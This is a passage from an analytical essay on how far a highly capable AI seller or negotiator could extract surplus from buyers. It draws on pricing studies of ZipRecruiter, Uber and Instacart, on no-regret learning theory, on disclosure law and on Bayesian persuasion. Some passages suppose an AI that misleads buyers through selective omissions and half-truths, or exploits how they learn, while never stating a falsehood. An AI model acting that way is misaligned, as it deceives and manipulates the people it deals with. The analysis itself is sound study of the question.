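| Pricing | Predicted revenue per prospective customer | Predicted customer surplus |
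|---|---|---|
| 327 dollars for everyone | 39.01 | 95.22 |
| Individual prices | 46.57 | 71.41 |

Serving another customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so its revenue is roughly its gain. On these figures, individual pricing raises the seller's share of the surplus from about 29 to 39 percent. Although 63 percent of customers would pay less than $327, losses among the minority who would pay most reduce customers' total surplus by a quarter.

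In the second experiment, Dubé and Misra tested the model on new customers. They capped individual prices at 499 dollars because ZipRecruiter did not want to charge anyone more. Revenue per prospective customer was 22.57 dollars at the standard price, 37.79 at a flat 249, and 41.59 with individual prices. The advantage of individual prices over the flat 249 is a little uncertain (p = 0.069), but all three results came close to the model's predictions.

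Most of the improvement came from discovering that the old price was far too low, which took no personal data. ZipRecruiter raised its price to 249 dollars soon after the first experiment and kept it there for years. Sellers who set prices too low by accident leave their customers a good deal of surplus, and a more capable seller could take much of it while still charging everyone the same price.

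Individual prices still earned only about 30 percent of what perfect price discrimination would have earned. Dubé and Misra doubt that any firm could achieve perfect price discrimination with consumer data, because people's choices vary unpredictably even when a seller has their detailed purchase history. They also tried 62 combinations of the customer details. Every one left customers with less total surplus than the best single price did, so none produced the kind of sorting that Bergemann and colleagues proved could help buyers. But giving the seller more details did not always make customers worse off, and some restrictions on data would have hurt them on balance. The price cap helped them more, reducing their loss compared with a flat price of 327 from 25 percent to 2 percent.

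These surplus figures are less certain than the revenue figures. About a quarter of the recommended prices were above 399 dollars, the highest price in the first experiment, so they depend on the model's assumptions about untested prices.

### Uber's riders and drivers

Uber has far more data than a registration form provides, but in its early years it left riders a great deal of surplus. *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) estimates that riders in four American cities gained about 2.9 billion dollars from UberX, Uber's standard service, in 2015, or about 1.60 dollars for each dollar they spent. The estimate is based on almost 50 million observations of riders deciding whether to accept a fare. Because Uber raised fares in steps when demand was high, riders in nearly identical conditions sometimes saw noticeably different prices, and the paper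 compares how they responded.

If Uber kept a quarter of each fare, riders gained more than six times as much as Uber took in commission, or over $1.50 per dollar of fare. *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy* (Lam and Liu, 2017) estimates a lower gain of 72 cents per dollar for Uber and Lyft in New York, allowing for riders switching to taxis and public transport. Both figures come from a period when fares depended mainly on the trip and local demand, so they measure how much was available for a seller to take more than how much a seller could take by trying.

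More recent evidence comes from drivers who sell their labour through Uber. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, who had used data protection law to get their records from the company. Until 2023, fares in Britain depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed percentage, most recently 25 percent. Uber then introduced an algorithm that sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers cannot see the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers about it.

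After the change, Uber's average cut stayed at 25 percent, but its median cut rose to 29 percent, and on some trips it took more than half. It took the largest percentages from the most expensive trips. Drivers' average pay per hour, including time waiting for work, fell from £22.20 to £19.06, adjusted for inflation and before drivers' costs. Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour. Uber's revenue per hour of driving, after paying drivers, rose 38 percent, from £8.47 in the period from 2020 to early 2022 to £11.70 in 2023 and 2024.

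One would expect this from an intermediary that predicts what each side will accept and keeps the difference. However, Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the algorithm's effect from changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers. The earlier period for the 38 percent figure includes the pandemic, and the drivers were volunteers who may have been unusually dissatisfied. Uber rejected the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The separation of fares from pay is well documented and gives Uber the opportunity to take more, but it is unclear how much of the fall in pay it caused.

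### Instacart's price tests

In September 2025, volunteers across the United States filled identical baskets on Instacart, a grocery delivery service, at the same time and from the same stores. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, analyses results from the 193 of 437 volunteers whose records were complete enough. Nearly three quarters of the items had more than one price. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and basket totals varied by about 7 percent.

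The data do not show personalised pricing, although news coverage treated the price differences that way. The researchers found no meaningful link between the prices people saw and their age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart. The pattern fits random testing, in which a seller varies prices to learn how shoppers respond. Instacart said, in a statement quoted by CBS (2025), that retailers had long run such tests in their physical stores. Groundwork Collaborative's estimate that the differences could cost a family 1,200 dollars a year looks too high for most people, since it compares a family that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. Under random testing, the differences would largely average out.

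A seller still finds out what to charge by randomly testing prices. ZipRecruiter ran such an experiment before it set individual prices. Instacart advertised that its pricing software could raise a store's sales by 1 to 3 percent, and told retailers that shoppers would not know they were in an experiment.

Instacart ended the programme on December 22, 2025, soon after shoppers learned of it (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025). By then the company faced a public backlash and an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency (Groundwork Collaborative, *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments*, 2025).

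### Rules on personalised prices

In January 2025, the FTC published early findings on what it calls surveillance pricing, meaning prices based on personal data. Its staff studied firms that sell pricing tools and found that the tools could use details such as a shopper's location and browsing history. The staff did not measure how much more anyone paid.

Since November 2025, New York State has generally required businesses to tell customers when an algorithm uses their personal data to set individual prices. The notice does not limit the price, so it helps only customers who can buy elsewhere or complain.

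In 2026, lawmakers moved towards banning prices based on personal data. New Jersey's governor signed the Fair Price Protection Act in July. It bans grocery prices based on personal data, including data from cameras, sensors and biometric monitoring in stores (MediaPost, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026). Stores also may not install new electronic shelf labels for a year (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). New York's legislature sent its governor a bill against individualised prices for certain products and services (Law360, *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*), and the New York City Council approved a measure covering goods and services in general (Law360, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). In California, a similar bill was still awaiting a vote near the end of the legislative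 session (CBS News, *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*).

If ZipRecruiter's customers are typical, a ban on using personal data to set prices would raise buyers' total surplus but make most of them pay somewhat more. It would restrict an AI negotiator less than a shop that posts prices, because the negotiator learns from the buyer's own replies, which may not count as personal data under the law's definition.

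### How far this carries over to a superhuman seller

The data in these cases were coarse. ZipRecruiter's model used only what a firm had entered in a form, and a conversation with the firm's owner would reveal much more. A simple calculation shows how much a seller gains from better estimates. Suppose a seller who would accept 60 dollars for a bicycle estimates that a buyer would pay at most 100, and the buyer's true maximum is equally likely to be anywhere within some margin of error around that estimate. The seller makes one final offer.

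| Margin of error (dollars) | Best price | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 22.50 | 11.25 |
| 10 | 90 | 30.00 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 95 | 35.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 99 | 39.00 | 1.00 |

Once the estimate is reasonably good, the seller earns the most by charging the lowest amount the buyer might be willing to pay, so that she always buys. Her average information rent, the surplus she keeps, then equals the margin of error. A seller that is right to within a dollar takes more than 97 percent of the surplus. It is unclear how small the error could get, because people often do not know exactly what they would pay, and even a superhuman seller cannot detect a figure that the buyer has not settled on.

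Resale limits price discrimination for many goods. If a shop sells the same bicycle to students for 70 dollars and to lawyers for 100, students can buy extra bicycles and sell them to lawyers for 85. ZipRecruiter did not face this problem, because customers cannot easily resell a recruitment service, and a firm that misdescribed itself to get a lower price would receive worse candidates. An AI selling advice, software or services tailored to one customer would also avoid this problem. For other goods, it could ban resale in the contract.

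Public anger stopped Instacart's price tests within weeks of the report, and fear of similar anger led ZipRecruiter to cap its prices. But people have to be able to compare prices before they can object to them. Exposing Instacart's tests took several hundred volunteers shopping for the same groceries at the same moment. If an AI negotiated a different package of terms with every customer, customers might have no matching deals to compare.

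The only way an AI negotiator could be worse off than these platforms is that its buyers can make counter-offers. ZipRecruiter's customers saw a posted price and had to pay it or leave. Even an AI that knows a buyer's reservation price to the dollar needs patience or a credible commitment to get it. But it could combine the two methods by talking with her for as long as she is willing to reveal something, then naming a final price.

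## What can be taken from a buyer who learns only from past results?

When the same buyer comes back every day, a seller can do more than guess what she would pay, because each day's price becomes part of the experience on which she bases her next decision. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the buyer looks only at past results, a seller who knows this and plans ahead can take nearly the whole surplus.

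### No-regret and mean-based learning

Suppose a website sells one advertising slot a day to a single advertiser, who chooses a bid each day and then sees the result. Her regret is the difference between what the best constant bid would have earned her over the whole period and what she earned. If the slot's value to her varies from day to day, the comparison is with the best constant bid for each value. A learning rule is "no-regret" if regret per day shrinks towards zero as the number of days grows, whatever the seller does.

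Many no-regret rules are also "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose the option with the highest average payoff so far. More exactly, if one option's total payoff trails another's by more than a small fraction γ of the number of rounds, the rule picks the trailing option with probability at most γ. One example is multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that makes an option more likely each time it yields a payoff.

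Real bidders may behave somewhat like this. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft's search engine Bing in which most advertisers' bids were consistent with no-regret learning, though the study did not identify the rules the advertisers used.

### Free slots, then expensive ones

In the paper's main example, restated here in dollars and over 1,200 days, the slot is worth 25 dollars to the advertiser on half of the days, 50 on a quarter and 100 on the other quarter. The order is random, and only she knows what the slot is worth each day. All the slots together are worth about 60,000 dollars to her. A seller who charges a constant price can earn at most 30,000.

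The seller accepts only two bids, $0 and $100. A buyer who bids $0 pays nothing and doesn't get the slot. A buyer who bids $100 wins the slot and pays a price the seller chooses, which never exceeds the bid. The seller charges nothing for the first 600 days and $100 for the remaining 600.

The advertiser keeps a separate record for each kind of day. By day 600, bidding 100 has an excellent record on all of them, so she carries on:

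| Value of the slot | Gain while it is free | Loss once it costs 100 | Net gain | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 0 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

On days when the item is worth 25 dollars to her, she loses 75 dollars per purchase. By day 800 these losses have cancelled her earlier gains, and she stops buying on such days. On days when it is worth 50 dollars, her earlier gains last until the end, so she keeps buying. The seller collects 40,000 dollars, a third more than the best constant price would earn.

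A seller who offers more bids can do better still. Each bid is first a bargain and then overpriced, and the seller times these periods so that the advertiser buys every day and finishes with almost nothing. The theorem is that against any mean-based buyer, and for any ε above zero, the seller can earn at least

(1 − ε) × *V* × *T* − o(*T*)

where *V* is the average value of the item, *T* is the number of rounds, and o(*T*) is an amount that becomes negligible per round as *T* grows. The same price schedule works for every distribution of values, so the seller does not need the data on buyers that individual pricing requires. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, extended the result to several competing buyers, with an auction that they themselves call "fairly impractical".

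The seller cannot take more than the full value, because a buyer who can always bid 0 would regret an overall loss. Her outside option therefore still protects her from a loss over the whole period, but not on each purchase. In the example, she paid more than the slot was worth to her in 250 of her 400 paid purchases.

### Two ways to lose less

The advertiser could refuse ever to bid more than the slot is worth to her that day. In many common auction formats, overbidding never pays, so she would give up nothing. Braverman and colleagues show that the seller can still earn more than a constant price would bring, by starting high and coming down. Suppose a bid of 50 always wins and costs 50, while a bid of 25 loses for the first 400 days and afterwards wins and costs 25. On 100-dollar days, the advertiser would do better to switch to 25 from day 401. But because the lower bid lost for the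 first 400 days, its record catches up with that of the higher bid only on the last day, so she pays 50 on 100-dollar days throughout. The seller earns 35,000 dollars in total.

If the buyer's values are spread over a very wide range, a seller who lowers the price in this way can earn any multiple of what the best constant price would earn, yet still take only a tiny fraction of the full value.

The other defence is to apply lessons from one kind of day to another. After day 800 in the first example, the advertiser has stopped buying on 25-dollar days but is still overpaying on 50-dollar days. If she had followed the same policy on 50-dollar days as on 25-dollar days, she would have kept 5,000 dollars of her gains. Braverman and colleagues construct a no-regret rule that makes this comparison for every pair of values. A seller facing this rule can do no better than charge the ordinary monopoly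 price every day.

### The Stackelberg value and swap regret

The monopoly price is an example of a more general benchmark, the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can get by committing to a strategy first and letting the other side choose its best response. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that a player can secure almost this much per round against any no-regret learner by playing the same strategy every time. If the learner is mean-based, the player can get more in some games.

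Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains how with a small game. The leader plays Up or Down, and the learner picks Left, Middle or Right. Right always earns the learner zero. Against Up, Left earns the learner slightly more than zero and Middle loses 1. Against Down, Left loses 1 and Middle earns 1. The leader gains 2 when it plays Down and the learner picks Right, and never gains otherwise. No constant strategy earns the leader more than zero.

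Suppose the leader plays Up for the first half of the game and Down for the second. The learner starts with Left and drops it soon after the leader switches. Middle is now the best choice, but its average payoff is still very low because of the first half, so the learner moves to Right and stays there. The leader earns about 2 per round for most of the second half, or about 1 per round over the whole game.

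A learner can avoid this by keeping its swap regret low. Swap regret measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing one choice with another in every round where it made that choice. In the rounds where the learner picked Right, Middle would have earned 1 each time. A learner that tracks this switches to Middle almost at once, and the leader then loses 2 per round. Such learners are not hard to build, and Hartline describes a standard construction that runs one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each available choice.

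The general proof groups the rounds by the learner's choice. Within each group, low swap regret means that the choice was close to the best response to the leader's average behaviour. So the leader got little more there than it would have by committing to that behaviour, and such a commitment earns at most the Stackelberg value. If this holds in every group, the leader's average payoff over all rounds is also at most slightly above the Stackelberg value.

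Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that low swap regret is also necessary to hold the other side to its Stackelberg total. If a learner's swap regret can reach *R*, there is a game in which the other side earns *R*/2 more than that total. But low swap regret can take a long time to protect the learner. Hartline points out that if two choices differ by a cent to the learner and by a dollar to the other side, even a very small regret can be worth a lot to the other side.

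### Private values, budgets and several learners

These results on swap regret assume that the learner has no private information. Mansour and colleagues show that a buyer whose value varies can lose more than the benchmark even if her swap regret is low for each value separately.

Buyers in repeated auctions now have a simple remedy. The buyer keeps a single plan for all values, which sets how often she makes each bid and saves the highest bids for the rounds when the item is worth most to her. After each round she adjusts the plan according to how much a small change to it would have gained her. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, proves that any no-regret algorithm, including multiplicative weights, is safe when all the bidders use it this way. The seller then earns no more on average than from the best one-off auction, even if it changes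 the auction format every round, provided that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, obtain similar protection for a single buyer who does not know in advance how her own values are distributed. They also show that a buyer can do well by the usual standard without being safe. In their example, the buyer does better than any fixed strategy would have done, but the seller still takes more than the monopoly revenue from her.

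No learner with a budget can guarantee low regret against every opponent, because money spent today is not available tomorrow. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) examines a rule that large advertising platforms use, which bids a fraction of each item's value, lowering the fraction after overspending and raising it after underspending. A rival bidder can predict this rule perfectly, and can also gain by overspending in one phase and saving in another. The paper's benchmark includes the gain from shifting spending in this way. Anything the rival gains beyond the benchmark shrinks towards zero per auction, as long as the learner's values are never tiny compared with the rival's. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), by the same researchers, gives a more complicated rule that provides such protection in every game with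 budgets.

Protection is harder when there are several learners. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider a marketplace whose owner knows more than any of its sellers. Even if each seller uses a rule with low swap regret, the owner can sometimes manipulate them as a group. The sellers can prevent this by coordinating their choice of algorithms, but in general that requires computing a Nash equilibrium every round, which has no known efficient method. A manipulator can also do worse against several learners, however. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which two learners hold their opponent below its Stackelberg value.

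### How hard is it to find the best plan?

*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gave the first proof that planning against a known learner can be computationally hard. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of mean-based learners. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can come close to the best plan in every game.

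A superhuman AI would face the same limit, but the limit gives buyers little protection. The proof concerns the best possible plan in the hardest games, but a seller only needs a profitable plan for the game it is in. Braverman and colleagues have already given a plan for selling one item repeatedly to a mean-based buyer that takes nearly all the gains from trade.

### Do people buy like this?

The seller in the example follows the rules of formally fair exchange. The advertiser authorises every payment by bidding 100, and the seller never says that the slots will stay free. But the advertiser agrees to a maximum before she knows the price. A shopper who sees a price tag of 100 dollars on something worth 25 to her will not buy it, however many she has had for free. The result therefore applies best to purchases that people make by standing instruction, such as automated bids and automatically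 renewing subscriptions.

Suppose a streaming service is worth 10 dollars a month to a subscriber. It is free for six months and then costs 20. If she judges it by everything she has got out of it so far, she stays for another six months and ends up with no gain at all. If she reads her first bill, she cancels at once. (Some subscribers stay because leaving is costly, which is a different mechanism.)

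People also look ahead, and most expect an introductory price to end. They warn each other about price rises, and a customer who arrives after the free period has no good past results to mislead her. An advertiser who judged bids only by the past month's results would stop overpaying within about two weeks, but the seller could then tempt her back with another free period.

Braverman and colleagues accept that a more thoughtful buyer would do better, but ask how she is supposed to know that the expensive rounds will continue. Search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices, so advertisers cannot work out how today's bid will affect tomorrow's price. A person dealing with a far more capable AI could be in a similar position because she could not reliably predict its plans and would have little except past results to go on. Some evidence suggests that the theory describes people as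 well as software. Hartline reports that Nisan and Noti (2017) used people's bids in several experiments to estimate how much the items were worth to them, assuming that bidders tend to have low regret. Their estimates were better than those of classical models.

The protective rules are encouraging because a buyer can use them without being as clever as the seller. A fairly simple program with low swap regret would limit even a superhuman opponent to its Stackelberg value in the long run. However, the program needs many rounds to learn, so it does not help with a one-time purchase such as a house.

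The Stackelberg value can also be nearly the whole surplus. An AI that could tell what the slot was worth to the advertiser each day would charge $99.99 when it was worth $100, $49.99 when it was worth $50 and $24.99 when it was worth $25. Any no-regret buyer would learn to accept, since each refusal would cost her a cent.

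## How much can a better-informed party gain without lying?

A party can also profit from knowing something about the goods or the market that the other side does not. Such gains can exceed the surplus, as in the sale of the bicycle with the worn frame. American law allows much of this, although fraud covers more than false statements.

### Tobacco and the peace of Ghent

The leading American case is *Laidlaw v. Organ*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1817. In February 1815 the merchant Hector Organ was negotiating in New Orleans to buy 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco. War with Britain had closed the foreign market. On the night of the 18th, three men returned from the British fleet with news that the two countries had signed a peace treaty at Ghent. One of the men had a brother with a one-third interest in the profits of Organ's purchase, and the brother told Organ the news the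 next morning.

Organ called on the seller's agent, Francis Girault, soon after sunrise. Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. Organ apparently gave no answer, and Girault sold him the tobacco for $7,544.69. A handbill announced the peace at eight o'clock, about when they closed the deal. The tobacco rose in value by 30 to 50 percent, or roughly $2,300 to $3,800.

The sellers took the tobacco back, and Organ sued. Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to share the news. He thought a duty to share it would be difficult to keep within proper limits when both sides have equal access to the information. But he added that neither side may say or do anything that tends to deceive the other, and he sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had done so. The sellers' lawyer had argued that silence in reply to a direct question was as misleading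 as a false answer. Organ's lawyer replied that Girault could have insisted on an answer, and called equal knowledge between traders a "romantic equality".

Cicero had posed the same problem with the roles reversed. He asked whether a merchant who reaches Rhodes with corn during a famine, and knows that many more loaded ships are close behind, may sell at the famine price without mentioning them. A footnote in the published case reprints a discussion by the French jurist Robert-Joseph Pothier, who imagined corn that sells for 100 livres today and will certainly be worth 20 in two days. Pothier found the merchant's profit hard to excuse in conscience, but accepted that no court would hear the buyers' complaint, because commerce suffers if people can easily undo their contracts.

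### When silence counts as a false statement

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, defines a misrepresentation as an assertion that does not match the facts. Its commentary includes half-truths, which are true as far as they go but mislead because of what they leave out. Under the sections that Verkerke (2014) reprints in a contracts casebook, a party is also treated as having denied a fact if it

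- acts to stop the other side from learning the fact;
- keeps quiet when the fact would stop an earlier statement from misleading;
- lets the other side contract under a mistake about a basic assumption, where silence falls short of good faith and fair dealing;
- lets the other side misunderstand what the written contract contains or does;
- says nothing to someone who has a right to know because of a relationship of trust.

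The other side can usually cancel the contract if it had good reason to rely on the misrepresentation.

Courts have disagreed about whether a party must correct the other side's mistaken basic assumption. In *Obde v. Schlemeyer* (1960), decided by the Washington Supreme Court, the owners of an apartment house had hired a specialist to treat it for termites. They declined to pay for tearing up a basement floor, and he refused to guarantee the result. His repairs removed the visible signs. The owners then sold the building to a couple who never asked about termites. The court held that the owners should have told the couple anyway, because the infestation was dangerous and a reasonable inspection would not have revealed it. It upheld damages of $3,950. A Massachusetts court had decided a very similar case the other way in 1942.

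In *Hill v. Jones* (1986), the Arizona Court of Appeals adopted a rule from Florida that home sellers must disclose any fact they know that materially affects the value of the house, if the buyer does not know it and cannot readily observe it. The court added that a buyer's question can create a duty to disclose even an immaterial fact. In Arizona, Organ might have lost the tobacco because he stayed silent.

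New York traditionally left house buyers to look after themselves, unless the seller had disclosed only some of the relevant facts. In a case that Verkerke's casebook recounts, the seller of a plot mentioned two planned streets at its edges but left out a third that would cut it in half. He could have said nothing about streets, but once he mentioned two, he had to mention the third. The law firm WSHB's *Sellers Silence on Unfinished Repairs Sinks Summary Judgment in Real Estate Dispute* describes a similar case. A seller handed over engineers' letters indicating that her house appeared stable, but none of them mentioned a supporting wall that had never been installed. She failed to have the buyers' claim thrown out before trial.

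An AI instructed never to state a falsehood could still name two streets out of three, and a system that reasons well could find such omissions in almost any deal. An AI that also obeyed the law of fraud could not mislead buyers this way, and it would have less room for vague praise than a human seller. "This is a good bicycle for you" is an opinion, and buyers ordinarily rely on a seller's opinions at their own risk. But the Restatement lets them rely on an opinion if they reasonably believe the speaker has special skill or judgment, and they may sometimes take an opinion to imply that the speaker knows nothing that contradicts it.

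Many profitable facts fall outside these duties. A seller who has worked out that a buyer would pay 100 dollars for a bicycle does not have to tell her so, because she is not mistaken about what she would pay. Knowing that another company will launch a better model next month is more like knowing Organ's news than like knowing about termites. Wonnell (1991), in *The Structure of a General Theory of Nondisclosure*, observes that the outcome of cases has often depended on whether the fact was intrinsic or extrinsic to the goods, and on whether the silent party was selling or buying. Pothier excused silent buyers partly because sellers ought to know their own goods best. That reason does not apply if an AI buyer knows a family's land, or an inventor's patent, better than its owner does.

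### Investors and consumers

Federal securities law distinguishes sharply between silence and half-truth. Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation owned a business that stored a fuel oil containing about 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5 percent sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 the company announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its shares fell 41 percent.

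Rule 10b-5(b) bans untrue statements and omissions that make other statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), an investor sued under this rule, and the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that it does not cover pure omissions, even when another regulation requires the company to disclose the fact. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still enforce that regulation, and a separate statute covers facts missing from a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells new securities to the public. But an investor suing under Rule 10b-5(b) has to point to something the company said, so a company that avoids a subject altogether is safer from such a suit than one that discusses it incompletely.

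European consumers have broader protection. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids a business to leave out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. This applies even if the business has not told a half-truth.

Some European countries extend duties to inform beyond consumers. Since 2016, France's Civil Code has required anyone who knows a fact decisive for the other party's consent to reveal it, if that party has good reason to be unaware of it or trusts them to speak. The duty does not cover estimates of the goods' value. A French AI seller would have to mention the worn frame, but an AI buyer would not have to disclose its valuation of an old painting. German law recognises *culpa in contrahendo*, or fault in negotiating, which can make a party liable for its conduct before any contract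 exists. Kessler and Fine (1964), in *Culpa in Contrahendo, Bargaining in Good Faith, and Freedom of Contract*, wrote that the common law of England and America appeared to have no counterpart. *Culpable Silence* (1998) quotes a description of English law as traditionally hostile to duties of disclosure.

### Does cheap knowledge deserve protection?

Kronman (1978) gives the best-known defence of silence in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, part of which Verkerke reprints. Letting an informed party trade without sharing what it knows works like a property right in the information. If Organ had spent years cultivating well-placed friends, a duty to tell Girault would have wiped out his return on that effort, and other merchants would have stopped cultivating such friends. Sellers would also search less, because an informed buyer would have to give them the news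 for free.

If Organ heard of the peace by luck, a duty to disclose it would not discourage any effort to gather information. Kronman therefore distinguishes information acquired deliberately, at a cost, from information acquired by chance, and sees a good economic case for protecting only the first kind. He admits that courts would struggle to apply the distinction case by case. In Organ's case, for example, nobody can tell from the record how he came to know the friend who gave him the news. Kronman suggests that the law might instead set one rule for each class of information.

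A recent model supports the point about incentives. Procaccia (2025) considers a party that can investigate before committing to a contract of uncertain value. If the other side can see what that party learns, the party has too little incentive to investigate, whatever damages the law sets for breach.

However, some searches for information are not worth encouraging. *Mistake in Contract* describes a narrower version of Kronman's argument, in which the law protects deliberately acquired information only if it is also productive, meaning that it adds to total wealth. Organ's news hardly qualifies, because everyone in New Orleans was about to read it. Knowing it early moved perhaps 3,000 dollars from one merchant to another and created almost no wealth.

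Kronman's argument is weaker when the search costs almost nothing. Suppose parcels of farmland are worth 100,000 dollars each, but one in ten has lithium beneath it and is worth a million. A mining company that spends 50,000 dollars surveying each parcel has to gain 500,000 dollars from every find to cover its costs. If it had to tell the owner about the lithium before buying, it might never look. An AI that can spot the lithium in public satellite images for 5 dollars a parcel has to gain only 50 dollars per find. Even if the law required disclosure, the search would still be worthwhile as long as the AI could charge the owner a modest fee.

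By Kronman's reasoning, then, much of what a capable AI infers in passing should count as casual knowledge. The AI was expensive to build, and its developer could argue that profits from undisclosed facts helped pay for it. That argument is good for a system trained only to find undervalued land, but poor for a general-purpose system that the developer would have built anyway to sell its other services.

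Kronman also expects that letting the informed party stay silent will push the ignorant party to do her own research. She will do so only if she can find the answer for less than it is worth. If only a superhuman analyst could find it, letting the AI stay silent transfers her money to the AI's side without making her better informed, even though the AI could prevent her mistake with one sentence.

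Legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. According to *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law*, she predicts that courts will use the rules people would choose before knowing which side of a deal they would be on. Courts would then require disclosure of deep secrets, which the other side does not suspect, but usually not of shallow ones, unless the parties' starting positions are so different that they do not have equal chances of discovering the fact. Marshall's defense of silence in *Laidlaw* also assumed equal access to information. Few people negotiating with a superhuman AI would have equal access, so courts could impose a wider duty to disclose on such systems without abandoning that reasoning.

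### A truthful test that doubles sales

A seller that had to disclose every fact it knew would still have some control, because it could choose what to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, work out what this control is worth. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case and must report the result honestly to a judge.

The same numbers apply to a shop. Suppose it sells a product for 50 dollars that is worth 100 dollars to a buyer if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Thirty percent of the products are good, and nobody can tell which without a test. With no other information, a buyer expects a product to be worth 30 dollars, so they don't buy it.

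If the seller publishes the results of a perfect test, it sells only the 30 percent of products that are good. Each of those buyers gains 50 dollars, which averages 15 dollars across all prospective buyers. Suppose the seller instead commits to a coarser test that passes every good product and 3/7 of the bad ones. Of every 100 products, 30 good and 30 bad ones pass. A buyer who understands the test knows that a product that passes has an even chance of being good, so she values it at 50 dollars and is just willing to buy.

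| Test | Buyers who purchase | Seller's average revenue | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | 30% | 15 | 15 |
| Coarse | 60% | 30 | 0 |

If production costs nothing, either test creates an average surplus of 30 dollars. The coarse test raises the seller's share from half of it to all of it. Half the people who buy get something worthless, yet the seller has reported every result truthfully and they knew the odds. (If it let them think the test was perfect, it would be telling a half-truth.)

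A seller using an honest test can sell to at most 60 percent of buyers at this price. Before the test, the chance that a product is good is 30 percent. Buyers' beliefs after the test must also average 30 percent, since good news about some products means bad news about others. If a fraction *q* of buyers end up at least 50 percent confident, which is enough to buy, then 0.5*q* ≤ 0.3, so *q* ≤ 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging condition is the only limit on the beliefs a test can produce.

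To find the best test in general, they plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. The height of the curve at the starting belief is the most the sender can get. In the shop, the share of buyers who purchase jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 50 percent. The curve rises in a straight line to that point, so its height at 30 percent is 0.6. Under the best test, those who buy are only sure enough to be indifferent between buying and not buying, and those who walk away are certain that the product is bad.

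The result also limits what a superhuman AI could do, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain with the same rational receiver. At a price of 50, an AI could sell to more than 60 percent of buyers only if some of them misjudged the odds or reasoned badly.

The fixed price also matters. A seller free to choose its price could charge 30 dollars for untested products, sell to everyone, and keep the whole surplus. Designing a test helps the seller when a regulation or a public price list fixes the price, or when buyers differ in ways that the seller cannot exploit with a single price.

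The seller also has to know how loss-averse its buyers are. Suppose losing a dollar bothers a buyer twice as much as gaining one pleases her. She then has to be two-thirds sure that the product is good before she buys, so a pass on the coarse test no longer persuades her. With the best test for such buyers, which passes only 3/14 of the bad products, the seller sells to 45 percent of them. Robertson, who adds loss aversion to the prosecutor example, finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates how loss-averse the judge is. An AI that could estimate each buyer's loss aversion would rarely make that mistake.

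Buyers must also know how the test works and trust the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the examples of drug trials, whose designs researchers register in advance, and schools' grading policies. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies senders who can sometimes override the official report. In the shop, if buyers think there is more than a 3 in 7 chance that the seller will replace the result with a pass, the seller can't sell anything at 50, even with a perfect test. A seller that everyone trusts never to falsify a result avoids this problem, so an AI's honesty makes a carefully chosen test more profitable.

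### What buyers can read into silence

A sceptical buyer can do much better against a seller who already knows the quality and can prove it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed this case in 1981 with models in which the seller can withhold information but cannot lie.

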